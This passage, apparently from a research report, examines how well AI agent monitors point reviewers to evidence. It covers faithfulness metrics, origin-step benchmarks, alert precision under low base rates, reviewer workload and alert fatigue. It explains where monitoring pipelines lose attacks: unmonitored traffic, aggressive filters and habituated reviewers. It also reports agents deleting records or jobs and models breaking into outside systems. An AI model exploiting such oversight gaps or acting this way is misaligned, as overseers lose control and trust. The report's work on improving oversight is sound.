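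The threshold also matters. In one prompt, the annotated span was "take advantage of marginalised groups in a business setting", and the model left out the last four words. The IoU was 0.55, which passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.6. On a separate collection of hate speech, where annotators often marked a single word, a trained Llama3.1-8b found 70% of the marked spans at a threshold of 0.5 and 95% at 0.1. Most of the misses at 0.5 were highlights that were in the right place but too wide. The extra width hardly matters in a short post, but a threshold of 0.1 also accepts a highlight ten times as long as the evidence, which in a transcript could mean several pages of log output.

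People don't mark the same words either. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), annotators looking for unsupported claims in scientific papers sometimes marked spans of different lengths for the same problem, and sometimes one of them marked nothing. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measured how much spans marked as translation errors overlapped. The F1 between two rounds of human annotation was 0.45, while four language models each scored 0.30 or 0.31 against the human rounds. The models were clearly worse, but 0.45 is a more realistic target for them than 1.

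A model's highlights can be correct even when they overlap little with human annotations. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) checked 216 model annotations by hand, without knowing which model had produced each one, and judged about half fully correct. The correct ones had only 24% overlap with the human annotations, or 51% if the error type didn't have to match. The researchers also checked 108 annotations by paid crowdworkers and judged only about 45% correct. An automatic comparison with those crowdworkers' annotations would therefore have penalised many good highlights.

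Experts are a better standard. On news articles containing propaganda techniques, experts' agreement with one another was 0.31, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 for the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may now be smaller.

### Removing the span, then keeping nothing else

Overlap with human marks can't show whether a pointer is faithful, because the annotators never saw what happened inside the monitor. DeYoung and colleagues test faithfulness by changing the input and running the model again:

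comprehensiveness = score(full transcript) − score(transcript without the span)

sufficiency = score(full transcript) − score(span alone)

Comprehensiveness is the same calculation as ablation, applied to all the text the pointer marks. A faithful pointer should have high comprehensiveness, because the monitor's score falls when the marked text is removed. Its sufficiency should be low because, despite the name, a low value means the marked text alone is enough to keep the score high.

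Suppose a monitor gives the invented 400-step run a score of 0.92, and its pointer marks the production password at step 112 and the deletion at step 305. Removing those two steps lowers the score to 0.31, so comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. Keeping only those steps gives a score of 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. If the alert threshold is 0.80, removing the two steps cancels the alert, and the two steps alone would still raise it. The pointer is faithful, and it also helps the reviewer.

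A faithful pointer can still be useless. Suppose most of the harmful runs used to train a different monitor came from one logging system, which writes a long string of random characters into every transcript. The monitor has learned to react to the string. It scores the same run 0.92 with the string included, 0.12 without it, and 0.90 when given the string alone. A pointer to the string does better on both measures than the pointer to the password and the deletion, but a reviewer can't learn from it what the agent did.

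Suppose that this faulty monitor also writes an explanation that quotes the deletion at step 305. An annotator would have marked the same lines, so the overlap is perfect. But the score is 0.90 without the deletion and 0.15 with the deletion alone, so the quotation is plausible but unfaithful.

| Text the pointer marks | Score without it | Score with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Helps the reviewer? |
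|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password and deletion | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Random string | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.02 | No |
| Deletion, quoted by the faulty monitor | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.77 | Yes, though it didn't cause the alert |

Developers need both measures because comprehensiveness, like any ablation, can also be low when another passage is enough to keep the score high. If that were the case here, the deletion would probably also score high on its own, and sufficiency would be close to zero. The faulty monitor's sufficiency is 0.77, so this explanation is unlikely.

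Neither measure has a natural pass mark, so DeYoung and colleagues compare each method with random word choices. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in a method's ranking and average the falls in the classifier's score. For a classifier of film reviews, the average fall was 0.058 with random words, 0.129 with the words that had the highest attention weights, and 0.187 with words chosen by LIME. Like ContextCite, LIME fits a simple model to the effects of random deletions. The attention weights matched the human marks better than LIME did, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a developer who chose by human agreement alone would have picked the less faithful method.

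Researchers also use the word "faithfulness" in other senses. Piano and colleagues asked seven people whether the spans from their best model justified its verdict that a prompt was malicious, and reported an average faithfulness of 2.89 out of 3. This rating measures how convincing the spans were, which the field usually calls plausibility, because nobody removed the spans and ran the model again.

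### Counting the problems that get no pointer

Completeness is the fraction of known problems that have at least one pointer. Suppose the agent in the invented run deletes the customer records, leaves the deletion out of its final report and posts the password on a forum. A monitor that points only to the deletion has a completeness of one third, even if that pointer is correct and faithful.

Comprehensiveness, despite its name, can't detect this gap because it depends only on what affected the monitor's score. If the forum post didn't affect the score, leaving it out of the pointer doesn't lower comprehensiveness.

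To measure completeness, researchers need to know about every problem in a transcript. Annotators often stop once they have marked enough text to support an answer, so DeYoung and colleagues had to pay for extra annotation on some of their collections before they could use recall to measure completeness. Researchers can instead plant the problems themselves. *HINTBench* puts one to three faults, such as the agent making a payment without confirming the recipient, in each of 400 synthetic runs. Together with 30 runs reconstructed from real cases, these contain 978 marked steps.

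Models find these steps much less reliably than they find the runs that contain them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 80.34 out of 100 for telling risky runs from safe ones, but 45.88 when it also had to name each faulty step and choose among five kinds of fault. Some of that drop comes from choosing the wrong kind of fault, not the wrong step. The location test was also fairly lenient, because an answer within three steps of the fault counted as a match. Up to seven steps could therefore count as correct for each fault, which is nearly 30% of the average 24-step run.

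A monitor could reach perfect completeness by highlighting the whole transcript, so a completeness score means little unless developers also publish how much text the pointers cover. Many tests of monitors don't score pointers. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for example, measures only whether a monitor detects misbehaviour, and leaves out the location to keep ambiguous labels out of the results.

### How well current systems find the origin step

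Pointers to the origin step have been tested more than other kinds, mostly on agents that failed at a task. Zhang and colleagues compared five existing methods with their own method, RCTA, on LongRCA Bench, their collection of 1,140 failed runs. Each method had to output one step. Exact accuracy requires the answer to match the step in the human reference label, while a looser measure accepts any answer within five steps of it. A missing or invalid answer counts as wrong. All the methods used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

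| Method | How it searches | Exact step | Within five steps | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | Reads the whole transcript in one prompt | 7.6% | 19.9% | 55.9 steps |
| Step-by-step | Reads the steps in order | 5.3% | 16.9% | 52.3 steps |
| Binary search | Repeatedly halves the transcript | 3.4% | 13.3% | 61.7 steps |
| ECHO | Combines the votes of several analyses | 13.2% | 24.7% | 50.4 steps |
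| FALAT | Follows dependencies between steps | 2.8% | 12.5% | 66.6 steps |
| RCTA | Collects candidate steps, then checks earlier instructions | 24.1% | 37.4% | 38.6 steps |

RCTA first divides the transcript into segments and has the model summarise each one and suggest suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps, along with earlier instructions that one agent gave another. Finally, the model judges whether the mistake was already in an instruction or first appeared when an agent carried it out.

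A stronger model helps only modestly. On a fixed sample of 200 runs, RCTA found the exact step in 27.0% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

Some wrong answers would still help a reviewer. In one run, agents planned a three-day trip on a budget of $1,200. At steps 73 to 77, the accommodation agent recorded five properties and treated each nightly price as the total for two nights. The reference label is step 73, but the agent recorded the property that was eventually chosen, at $317, in step 74. A method that answered 74 would be wrong on the exact measure, but a reviewer who opened that step would see the same mistake.

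Pointing to step 86 would be much less helpful. At that step, the planner divided up the money left after lodging, and its plan looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that the $317 is wrong. Later checks approved the budget, and one agent corrected a separate arithmetic error without noticing the wrong price. With two nights at $317 and flights at $596, the trip cost $1,230 before food. A developer sent to step 86 might try to fix the planner, which had only used the figure it received.

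Distance in steps is therefore a rough guide to a pointer's usefulness. If one agent gives a faulty instruction and another carries it out in the next step, a pointer that is off by one step identifies the wrong agent. In a different run, a pointer that is off by four steps may still fall within the same faulty output. A reviewer who reads a few steps on either side of the pointer would find the error in many near misses, but probably not when the pointer is off by 38.6 steps, RCTA's average.

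### Why the origin is harder to find than the evidence

A reviewer can usually confirm that a passage is evidence by reading it. Someone who sees a command deleting customer records knows that it matters to the alert, though several other passages might serve equally well. To confirm an origin step, the reviewer has to establish that the mistake wasn't present in any earlier step, that no agent repaired it later, and that it caused the failure. The last condition depends on what would have happened without the mistake, which the transcript doesn't show.

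Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that picking out the origin step is harder than retrieving text that contains it. In a separate test on the 200-run sample, the text RCTA retrieved included the origin step in 63.0% of runs, but RCTA named that step as the origin in only 28.0%. The retrieved text could include more than 80 steps, which is far too long for a pointer. Still, in more than a third of the runs, the retrieved text included the right step but the model named another or gave no valid answer.

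Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can settle such claims just by reading a finished transcript, because it doesn't show whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent at the point in question, change only the suspected part of its history, and let it continue. Shen and colleagues' restarts support this view, since they showed that many apparent first mistakes hadn't lowered the chance of success.

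Rerunning an agent can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from simulated runs and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saves had left out the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers included it, every copy matched the original. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so the result shows that saving and restoring a run can introduce errors, but not how often an agent's behaviour would change.

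Another way to get reliable labels is to plant the mistake, so that the right answer is known in advance. *ReCast* (2026) describes a collection called Who&When Pro, which was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping only the 12,326 that then failed. But those runs average only 7.5 steps, by Zhang and colleagues' count, and a planted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

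For natural failures, it is better to compare a method's accuracy with human agreement than with 100%. The LongRCA annotators agreed on the exact step in only about 40% of pairs and came within five steps of each other in 50.3%. On the 294 runs with more than one annotation, RCTA matched the step chosen by a randomly selected annotator 23.5% of the time and came within five steps 36.2% of the time. RCTA is well behind people, but by less than an accuracy of 24.1% seems to imply. *DeFA* (2026) partly accounts for annotator disagreement by scoring answers against a set of accepted positions, so a method isn't marked wrong for choosing a second defensible step.

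These origin scores can't be compared directly with the 0.84 in *REMEDy*, which comes from single prompts, where a model has only a few lines to search and partial overlap counts as a match. The same model may not be able to find evidence in 400 steps of tool output. A low origin score also doesn't mean that a monitor's evidence pointers are poor, because a reviewer can confirm that the agent in the invented run broke a rule without knowing which step was the origin. An engineer who wants to prevent another deletion does need to know the origin, but at current accuracy should treat the monitor's answer as a place to start looking.

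## Reviewer workload and the share of alerts that are real

A pointer can shorten the review of an alert, but a reviewer still has to open each one. The time pointers save each week depends on how many alerts arrive, how many are false, and how reviewers divide their time between finding the relevant passage and judging it.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the agents at a large company produce 100,000 transcripts in a week, and 10 of them contain a real problem. The monitor has a recall of 90%, so it flags 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless transcripts, which adds about 1,000 alerts. Reviewers receive about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real, so alert precision is about 0.9%.

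The reason is the base rate, the share of all transcripts that contain a real problem, which here is 1 in 10,000. With so many harmless transcripts, a small error rate produces far more false alerts than there are problems to find. If b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor wrongly flags:

alert precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Better recall would hardly increase the share of alerts that are real. A monitor that caught all 10 problems would raise 1,010 alerts, and 99% would still be false. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only 9 harmless transcripts in the week, or about 1 in 11,000.

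A monitor with 90% recall and 1% false positives can still produce mostly false alerts if real problems are rare. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson warned about in a 2000 paper on intrusion detection, the search for attacks in computer network traffic. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the field had largely forgotten the warning, and calculated the workload a typical error rate would create for a large organisation. Its network received 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets (small units of data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of them would raise about 443,000 false alerts an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

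No organisation would send a person an alert for every suspicious packet, and Erbacher accepts that false alerts are less of a problem when a detector judges whole sessions. Agent monitors likewise raise fewer false alerts if they combine the scores of a transcript's steps into one alert.

Test results can hide the problem because test sets usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Erbacher cites one set in which 40% of the cases were attacks. On a set with that mix, the same monitor from the invented week would have an alert precision of about 98%. A developer who had seen only that result would expect 1 alert in 60 to be false, but in the invented week more than 99 in 100 were.

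Erbacher found that some papers use "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, while others use it for the share of alerts that are false. In the invented week, the rate would be 1% by the first definition and 99% by the second.

### Filtering alerts before review

If the company adds a second filter that discards 95% of the alerts but keeps 80% of the real ones, about 50 alerts remain, and about 7 of them are real.

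| Stage | Alerts | Real problems among them | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | none yet | 10 of 100,000 | n/a |
| After the monitor | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| After the second filter | 50 | 7 | 14% |

The filter makes alert precision about 16 times higher, but it discards about two of the original 10 problems, and the monitor has already missed one. Reviewers never see these three, so the company cannot recover them by improving how it presents alerts.

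### Finding and judging

For each alert, a reviewer has to find the relevant passage and then judge whether the agent did something wrong. Suppose finding the passage takes 25 minutes and judging it takes 5. Reviewing 50 alerts a week then takes 25 hours. If a correct pointer cuts the search to 2 minutes, it takes just under 6 hours.

Filtering saves even more time. Without the second filter, reviewing the 1,009 alerts at 30 minutes each would take about 505 hours, more than 12 full-time reviewers could do in a week. Correct pointers on all of them would still leave 118 hours, or about a week's work for three reviewers. A company with a thousand alerts a week therefore needs a filter before it needs pointers, though correct pointers, unlike a filter, don't risk discarding real problems.

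The saving also depends on how long the judgement takes. Suppose an agent deleted production data and the reviewer has to ask the database team whether an earlier approval covered the deletion. If that takes an hour, a correct pointer cuts the review from 85 minutes to 62, a saving of 27% instead of 77%.

False alerts account for most of the time saved because they make up 43 of the 50 alerts. Without a pointer, they may take longer to review than real ones, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has to decide when to stop looking. Some researchers have argued that analysts can dismiss most false alerts at a glance, but Erbacher objects that nobody had validated this claim. If it were true of agent transcripts, pointers would save much less time than in this example.

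### What a wrong pointer costs

A wrong pointer costs time if the reviewer notices the mistake. Suppose the reviewer spends 2 minutes opening the marked passage and 5 minutes deciding that it doesn't explain the alert, then searches the transcript as usual. The review takes 37 minutes instead of 30. If pointers are right with probability p, the average time per alert is:

7p + 37(1 − p) = 37 − 30p minutes

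When 80% of the pointers are right, a review takes 13 minutes on average, and the week's 50 alerts take about 11 hours. Pointers break even when only 23% are right, because a correct pointer saves 23 minutes and a wrong one wastes 7.

RCTA, the most accurate of the origin-finding methods compared on LongRCA Bench, named the exact origin step in 24.1% of failed runs. At that rate, its pointers would barely save time for an engineer looking for the origin, at about 14 seconds per alert. RCTA came within five steps of the origin in 37.4% of failed runs. If the engineer could recognise the mistake from anywhere in that range, the pointers would save about 4 minutes per alert, less the time spent reading the extra steps.

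A wrong pointer does more harm when the reviewer doesn't notice the mistake. A reviewer sent to a harmless passage may see nothing wrong and close the alert after 7 minutes. If a fifth of the pointers are wrong and reviewers accept all of them, they will dismiss between one and two of the week's seven real alerts. The company would record an average of 7 minutes per alert, compared with 13 for a careful team using the same pointers. Review time is therefore a poor measure of whether pointers work unless someone also checks the dismissed alerts.

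### Why pointers don't raise alert precision

The share of alerts that are real depends on which transcripts the monitor and the filter let through, so pointers don't change it. With perfect pointers, 7 of the 50 alerts are still real, but the review time needed to find each real problem falls from about 3.5 hours to about 49 minutes.

A company might reasonably respond by accepting lower precision to catch more real problems. At 7 minutes each, reviewers could read about 200 alerts in the 25 hours they used to spend on 50, so the company could loosen the filter to discard 80% of alerts instead of 95%. If the looser filter kept 95% of the real ones, reviewers would see eight or nine real problems instead of seven, but alert precision would fall from 14% to about 4%. Reviewers would also have to stay attentive through about 190 false alerts a week, and the next section examines whether people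 can.

Pointers can raise precision indirectly if developers use them to correct the monitor. Erbacher argues that researchers should study false positives as closely as detected attacks, to learn what the false ones have in common and how to remove them. If developers used faithful pointers to trace 20 of the 43 false alerts to a single cause, such as the word "production" in file names, and fixed it, 30 alerts would remain, about 24% of them real.

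Removing duplicates also reduces the workload. Erbacher cites a survey by the security company FireEye in which 37% of the large companies polled received more than 10,000 security alerts a month. Of those alerts, 52% were false and 64% were redundant. If several agent alerts point to the same span or repeated command, software can group them so that a reviewer judges them once.

### How many alerts people read at Anthropic and OpenAI

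The second filter in the invented week has the same two rates as the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring, described earlier. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April document on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that before that stage, the monitor that reads both input and output flagged about 1% of the traffic it checked, and the one that reads only the agent's output flagged 1.2%. After filtering, researchers receive around 30 transcript summaries a week from the monitor that reads both, and they read about 50 runs a week in all.

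The 1% is a share of exchanges, and a long run contains many of them, so the share of runs with at least one flag could be considerably higher. Anthropic does not report how many of the 50 runs contained a real problem, so alert precision at the last stage is unknown.

The April figures also show how a better monitor can create more work. An early version of the monitor that reads both input and output gave its verdict without reasoning first and flagged 0.3% of traffic. The later version reasons before it answers. It caught all of a set of synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, compared with 92% for the earlier version. It also caught all five transcripts from an internal attack exercise, up from four. But it caught only five of seven real transcripts that staff had picked out for recklessness or security risk, while the earlier version caught six.

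Meanwhile, the share of traffic flagged had more than tripled. Some of the increase may reflect changes in how staff used the model, since the two figures come from different periods. But real problems are rare, so most of the additional flags were probably false, and the second stage had to remove them.

Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 Risk Report covers February to July. According to a security blog's account of it, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), roughly half of the tokens from agent programs now pass at some point through the monitor that reads both input and output. People still read about 50 runs a week. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

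The unchanged figure suggests that reviewers' time, more than the number of suspicious runs, determines how many runs people read. If so, the filters must become stricter as monitoring widens. In the invented week, doubling the traffic would produce 2,018 alerts, and the second filter would have to discard 97.5% of them to leave 50. The company could instead use correct pointers, which would let the same reviewers read more alerts.

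OpenAI's published figures give a similar weekly number. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026) reported that the company had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or around 46 a week. No real conversation triggered the highest level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, OpenAI's staff received a moderate alert for at most 1 run in 20,000.

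These figures don't show that OpenAI's monitor is more precise than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's 1,000 alerts are those left after the system had sorted cases by severity, while Anthropic's 1% is the share flagged before any filtering. Many of OpenAI's alerts also came from staff deliberately testing the system. Flagging those tests was correct, but a company that counts them as real incidents will overstate its alert precision in ordinary use.

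### When flags outnumber reviewers

Some searches produce so many flags that people can't read even a small fraction of them. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for outside investigators, and scanning them revealed a fourth incident.

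Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, so only about 1 in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts came from an incident of that severity. Reading all 9.2 million at 5 minutes each would have taken people about 380 working years. To pass on only 50 harmless transcripts, a second stage could wrongly flag no more than 1 in 184,000. Finding the four incidents again is some evidence that the search worked, but Anthropic already knew about all of them, so this doesn't show how many unknown incidents the search would have caught.

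METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, faced a similar difficulty with far fewer transcripts when it investigated a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a shared message board (METR, 2026). The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Reading all the transcripts would take one person more than six years if each took 10 hours, the estimate given earlier for 200,000 tokens.

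When alerts that need a human decision arrive faster than people can review them, a backlog grows. A team that can review 40 alerts a week but receives 50 will have 100 waiting after ten weeks. Anthropic had this problem with its training environments. By spring 2026, a person had to decide on every environment that the automated checks flagged, and faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. The company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During that time it flagged more than 10% of those environments and returned them to use only after repairs.

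Many of the flagged environments in that case really were faulty, which also shows that low alert precision isn't always the problem. Better pointers could have helped staff confirm the faults, but someone would still have had to repair them.

### Test attacks that never reach a reviewer

An attack leads to action only if the company monitors the run, the monitor flags it, the filters keep the alert and the reviewer escalates it. If those stages independently succeed 80%, 90%, 80% and 90% of the time, the system catches about 52% of attacks. A company that published only the monitor's 90% would make the system look much more effective than it is.

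GovAI's main criticism in its assessment is that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts built to contain harmful actions) but not how often these attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. GovAI replies that this reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

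Anthropic's April test used five inserted transcripts, which is too few to close this gap because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to almost 100%. About 60 transcripts would narrow the range to roughly 10 percentage points either way. Anthropic acknowledges that it regularly updates the filters without measuring the effect on recall, so the result may not describe the current version. It did not run a similar test on the output-only monitor's second stage.

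GovAI wants companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor for each kind of use, the share of synthetic test attacks that reach reviewers, the share of test attacks that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It adds that the review and escalation figures are of little use unless the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

Coverage matters because an unmonitored run can't raise an alert. The ai.rud.is account describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs at Anthropic while working outside the monitored traffic. Staff learned of it from the deletion itself and had no monitoring record to confirm their view that it was a mistake.

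Pointers could change the escalation figure most directly, since it depends on what reviewers do with the alerts they receive. GovAI's recommendations don't include alert precision or the minutes each review takes. A company would also need both to calculate how much its pointers save. It could collect them by recording the time and outcome of every review, hiding the pointer on a random half of the alerts, and having someone else recheck a sample of the dismissals.

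## Alert fatigue

A company that uses pointers to send its reviewers 200 alerts a week instead of 50 needs them to keep reading carefully after many false alerts. Several studies suggest that people can't do this, but the studies differ on why. Whether a pointer would help depends on the reason.

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of them false or trivial. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) complained in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that researchers use the term loosely. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) says that fatigue emerges when at least one of three measures exceeds what the organisation can tolerate: the share of alerts that nobody judges, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call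 malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. By that definition, a centre with too few analysts has alert fatigue even if every analyst stays accurate all day, because only the third measure describes a change in the analysts themselves.

### Other reasons for missing a real alert

A reviewer who dismisses a real alert may do so for any of four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

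| Explanation | Why the reviewer misses the problem | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | Attention falls the longer a person keeps watching, even if the alerts are good | Breaks and shorter shifts |
| Cry-wolf effect | Earlier false alerts have taught the reviewer to distrust the monitor | Fewer false alerts |
| Rarity | The reviewer has hardly ever seen a real problem and doesn't expect one | Planted test cases |
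| Reasonable economy | A careful look seldom finds anything, so the reviewer takes a quick one | Quicker checks or fewer false alerts |

The last of these is a choice about how to use time, not a failure of attention. Suppose a careful look takes 20 minutes longer than a quick one and raises the chance of recognising a real problem from 60% to 90%. If 14% of alerts are real, as they were after the invented company's second filter, careful looks add about 8 hours of work for each extra problem they catch. If 0.9% are real, as they were before that filter, they add more than 120 hours. At that lower rate, a reviewer who takes the quick look is choosing sensibly, unless missing a problem would harm the company more than losing three weeks of someone's time.

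These explanations are hard to separate in experiments because rare real events and frequent false alarms usually occur together. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a simulated alert system for such experiments, cites earlier research in which both made people perform worse. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) gave one group of participants security alarms that were 50% false and another group alarms that were 86% false. The second group had more reason to distrust the system, but real attacks also made up a smaller share of the alarms it saw, so either could explain a difference between the groups.

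### Permission prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what behaviour it measured. They worked in a test environment where a programming agent asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

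The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier would have allowed. They blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

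The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but also with the other explanations. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had been working longer, had seen more harmless requests and had good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

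The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, before they had much chance to tire, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work.

The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points and don't track any one tester's decline. Testers had little reason to read closely because no real project was at stake, so developers protecting their own files might do better. The classifier also did worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, letting 17% of those actions through. Anthropic warned that the classifier was no replacement for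 careful human review on high-stakes systems.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans are written in ordinary language, and users tend to have opinions about how they want their work done. The rejections show that the same users can stop and judge a request when it contains something they can judge, but not that they would notice a dangerous plan, since many of the rejected plans were probably safe ones that the user didn't like.

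### Code reviewers over seven months

A permission prompt takes a second to answer, but code review is slower and closer to the work of reading transcripts. When a coding agent proposes a change to a shared project, a person usually reads it and approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such proposals on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, from January to July 2025. The reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total.

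The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

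In the same projects, approvals of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' proposals also didn't get shorter, so easier work probably doesn't explain the rise.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was reliable, a growing backlog may have pushed them to approve, or they may have started inspecting the code less carefully. The researchers favour the last, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer problems have less to write. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, and all four main agents received updates during the period. They acknowledge that if the code improved,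 approving more of it was rational.

A September 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), makes careless reviewing look somewhat less likely. It examined the same reviews and confirmed the rise in approvals, but described it as small, at a quarter of a standard deviation. It also measured the quality of the comments, including how varied the vocabulary was, how often a comment named specific code and whether it suggested an action. Reviewers were writing fewer comments, but none of these measures declined as they gained experience.

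The follow-up also tested whether blander comments could warn a company that its reviewers were about to become less careful. But changes in approval mostly came before changes in how technical the comments were. A company could learn more about whether its reviewers are becoming less careful by planting known faults than by studying their comments. Both papers use the same data, so the follow-up does not independently confirm the rise in approvals.

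### Too many at once or too many over time

Medical software has interrupted doctors with warnings for decades, and hospitals keep good records of how doctors respond. Ancker and colleagues used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to compare two explanations of alert fatigue. One is that people receive more information than they can sort through, and the other is that they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, for instance to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

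The results supported overload as the explanation. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. For each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient, acceptance fell by a further 10%. The number of patients a clinician saw did not affect acceptance. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance of six newly introduced reminders should have declined in the months after their launch, but it did not.

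These associations may not be causal, because patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders and also leave the doctor less time for each one. Ancker and colleagues couldn't check which reminders were worth accepting, and doctors may have been right to ignore some, such as a third reminder about a vaccine the patient had already refused. Six reminders are also a small sample, and the researchers cite another study in which the response to one type of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Still, the results give companies a reason to group repeated agent alerts before worrying about how long their reviewers have been in the job.

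### False alarms in security operations

Security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's computer systems for attacks, are the closest match to teams that review agent alerts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners at seven centres. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. The analyst added that staff "still have to look at" the alerts.

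Most of that 99% were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the detection software correctly detected something that the organisation had a good reason to allow. The interviewees distinguished these from false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened. One example of a benign trigger was an alarm about outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly keep. In agent monitoring, an alert about a deletion that the database team had approved would be a benign trigger.

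Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking such alarms all day can exhaust analysts and eventually make them stop responding. They cite the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target, whose security staff didn't act on a correct alarm from a new detection tool. But interviews only record what analysts believe about their work and don't measure how many attacks they miss because of it. An earlier interview study, which Alahmadi and colleagues set out to re-examine, found that analysts didn't consider false positives a serious problem.

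Alert logs support the analysts' complaint about the number of alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million alerts from one centre over four years. According to Ndichu and colleagues, about 0.01% of that centre's daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

One response is to change the order in which analysts read alerts. Risk-based alerting gives an alert a higher score when, for example, several different kinds of alert have come from the same machine within an hour. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on eight collections of alerts. On average, a real alert ranked above a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% when the ranking used only the severity level of each detection rule. In a collection with 44 real alerts and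 9,142 false ones, the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the real ones, whereas ranking by severity would have put about 29 there.

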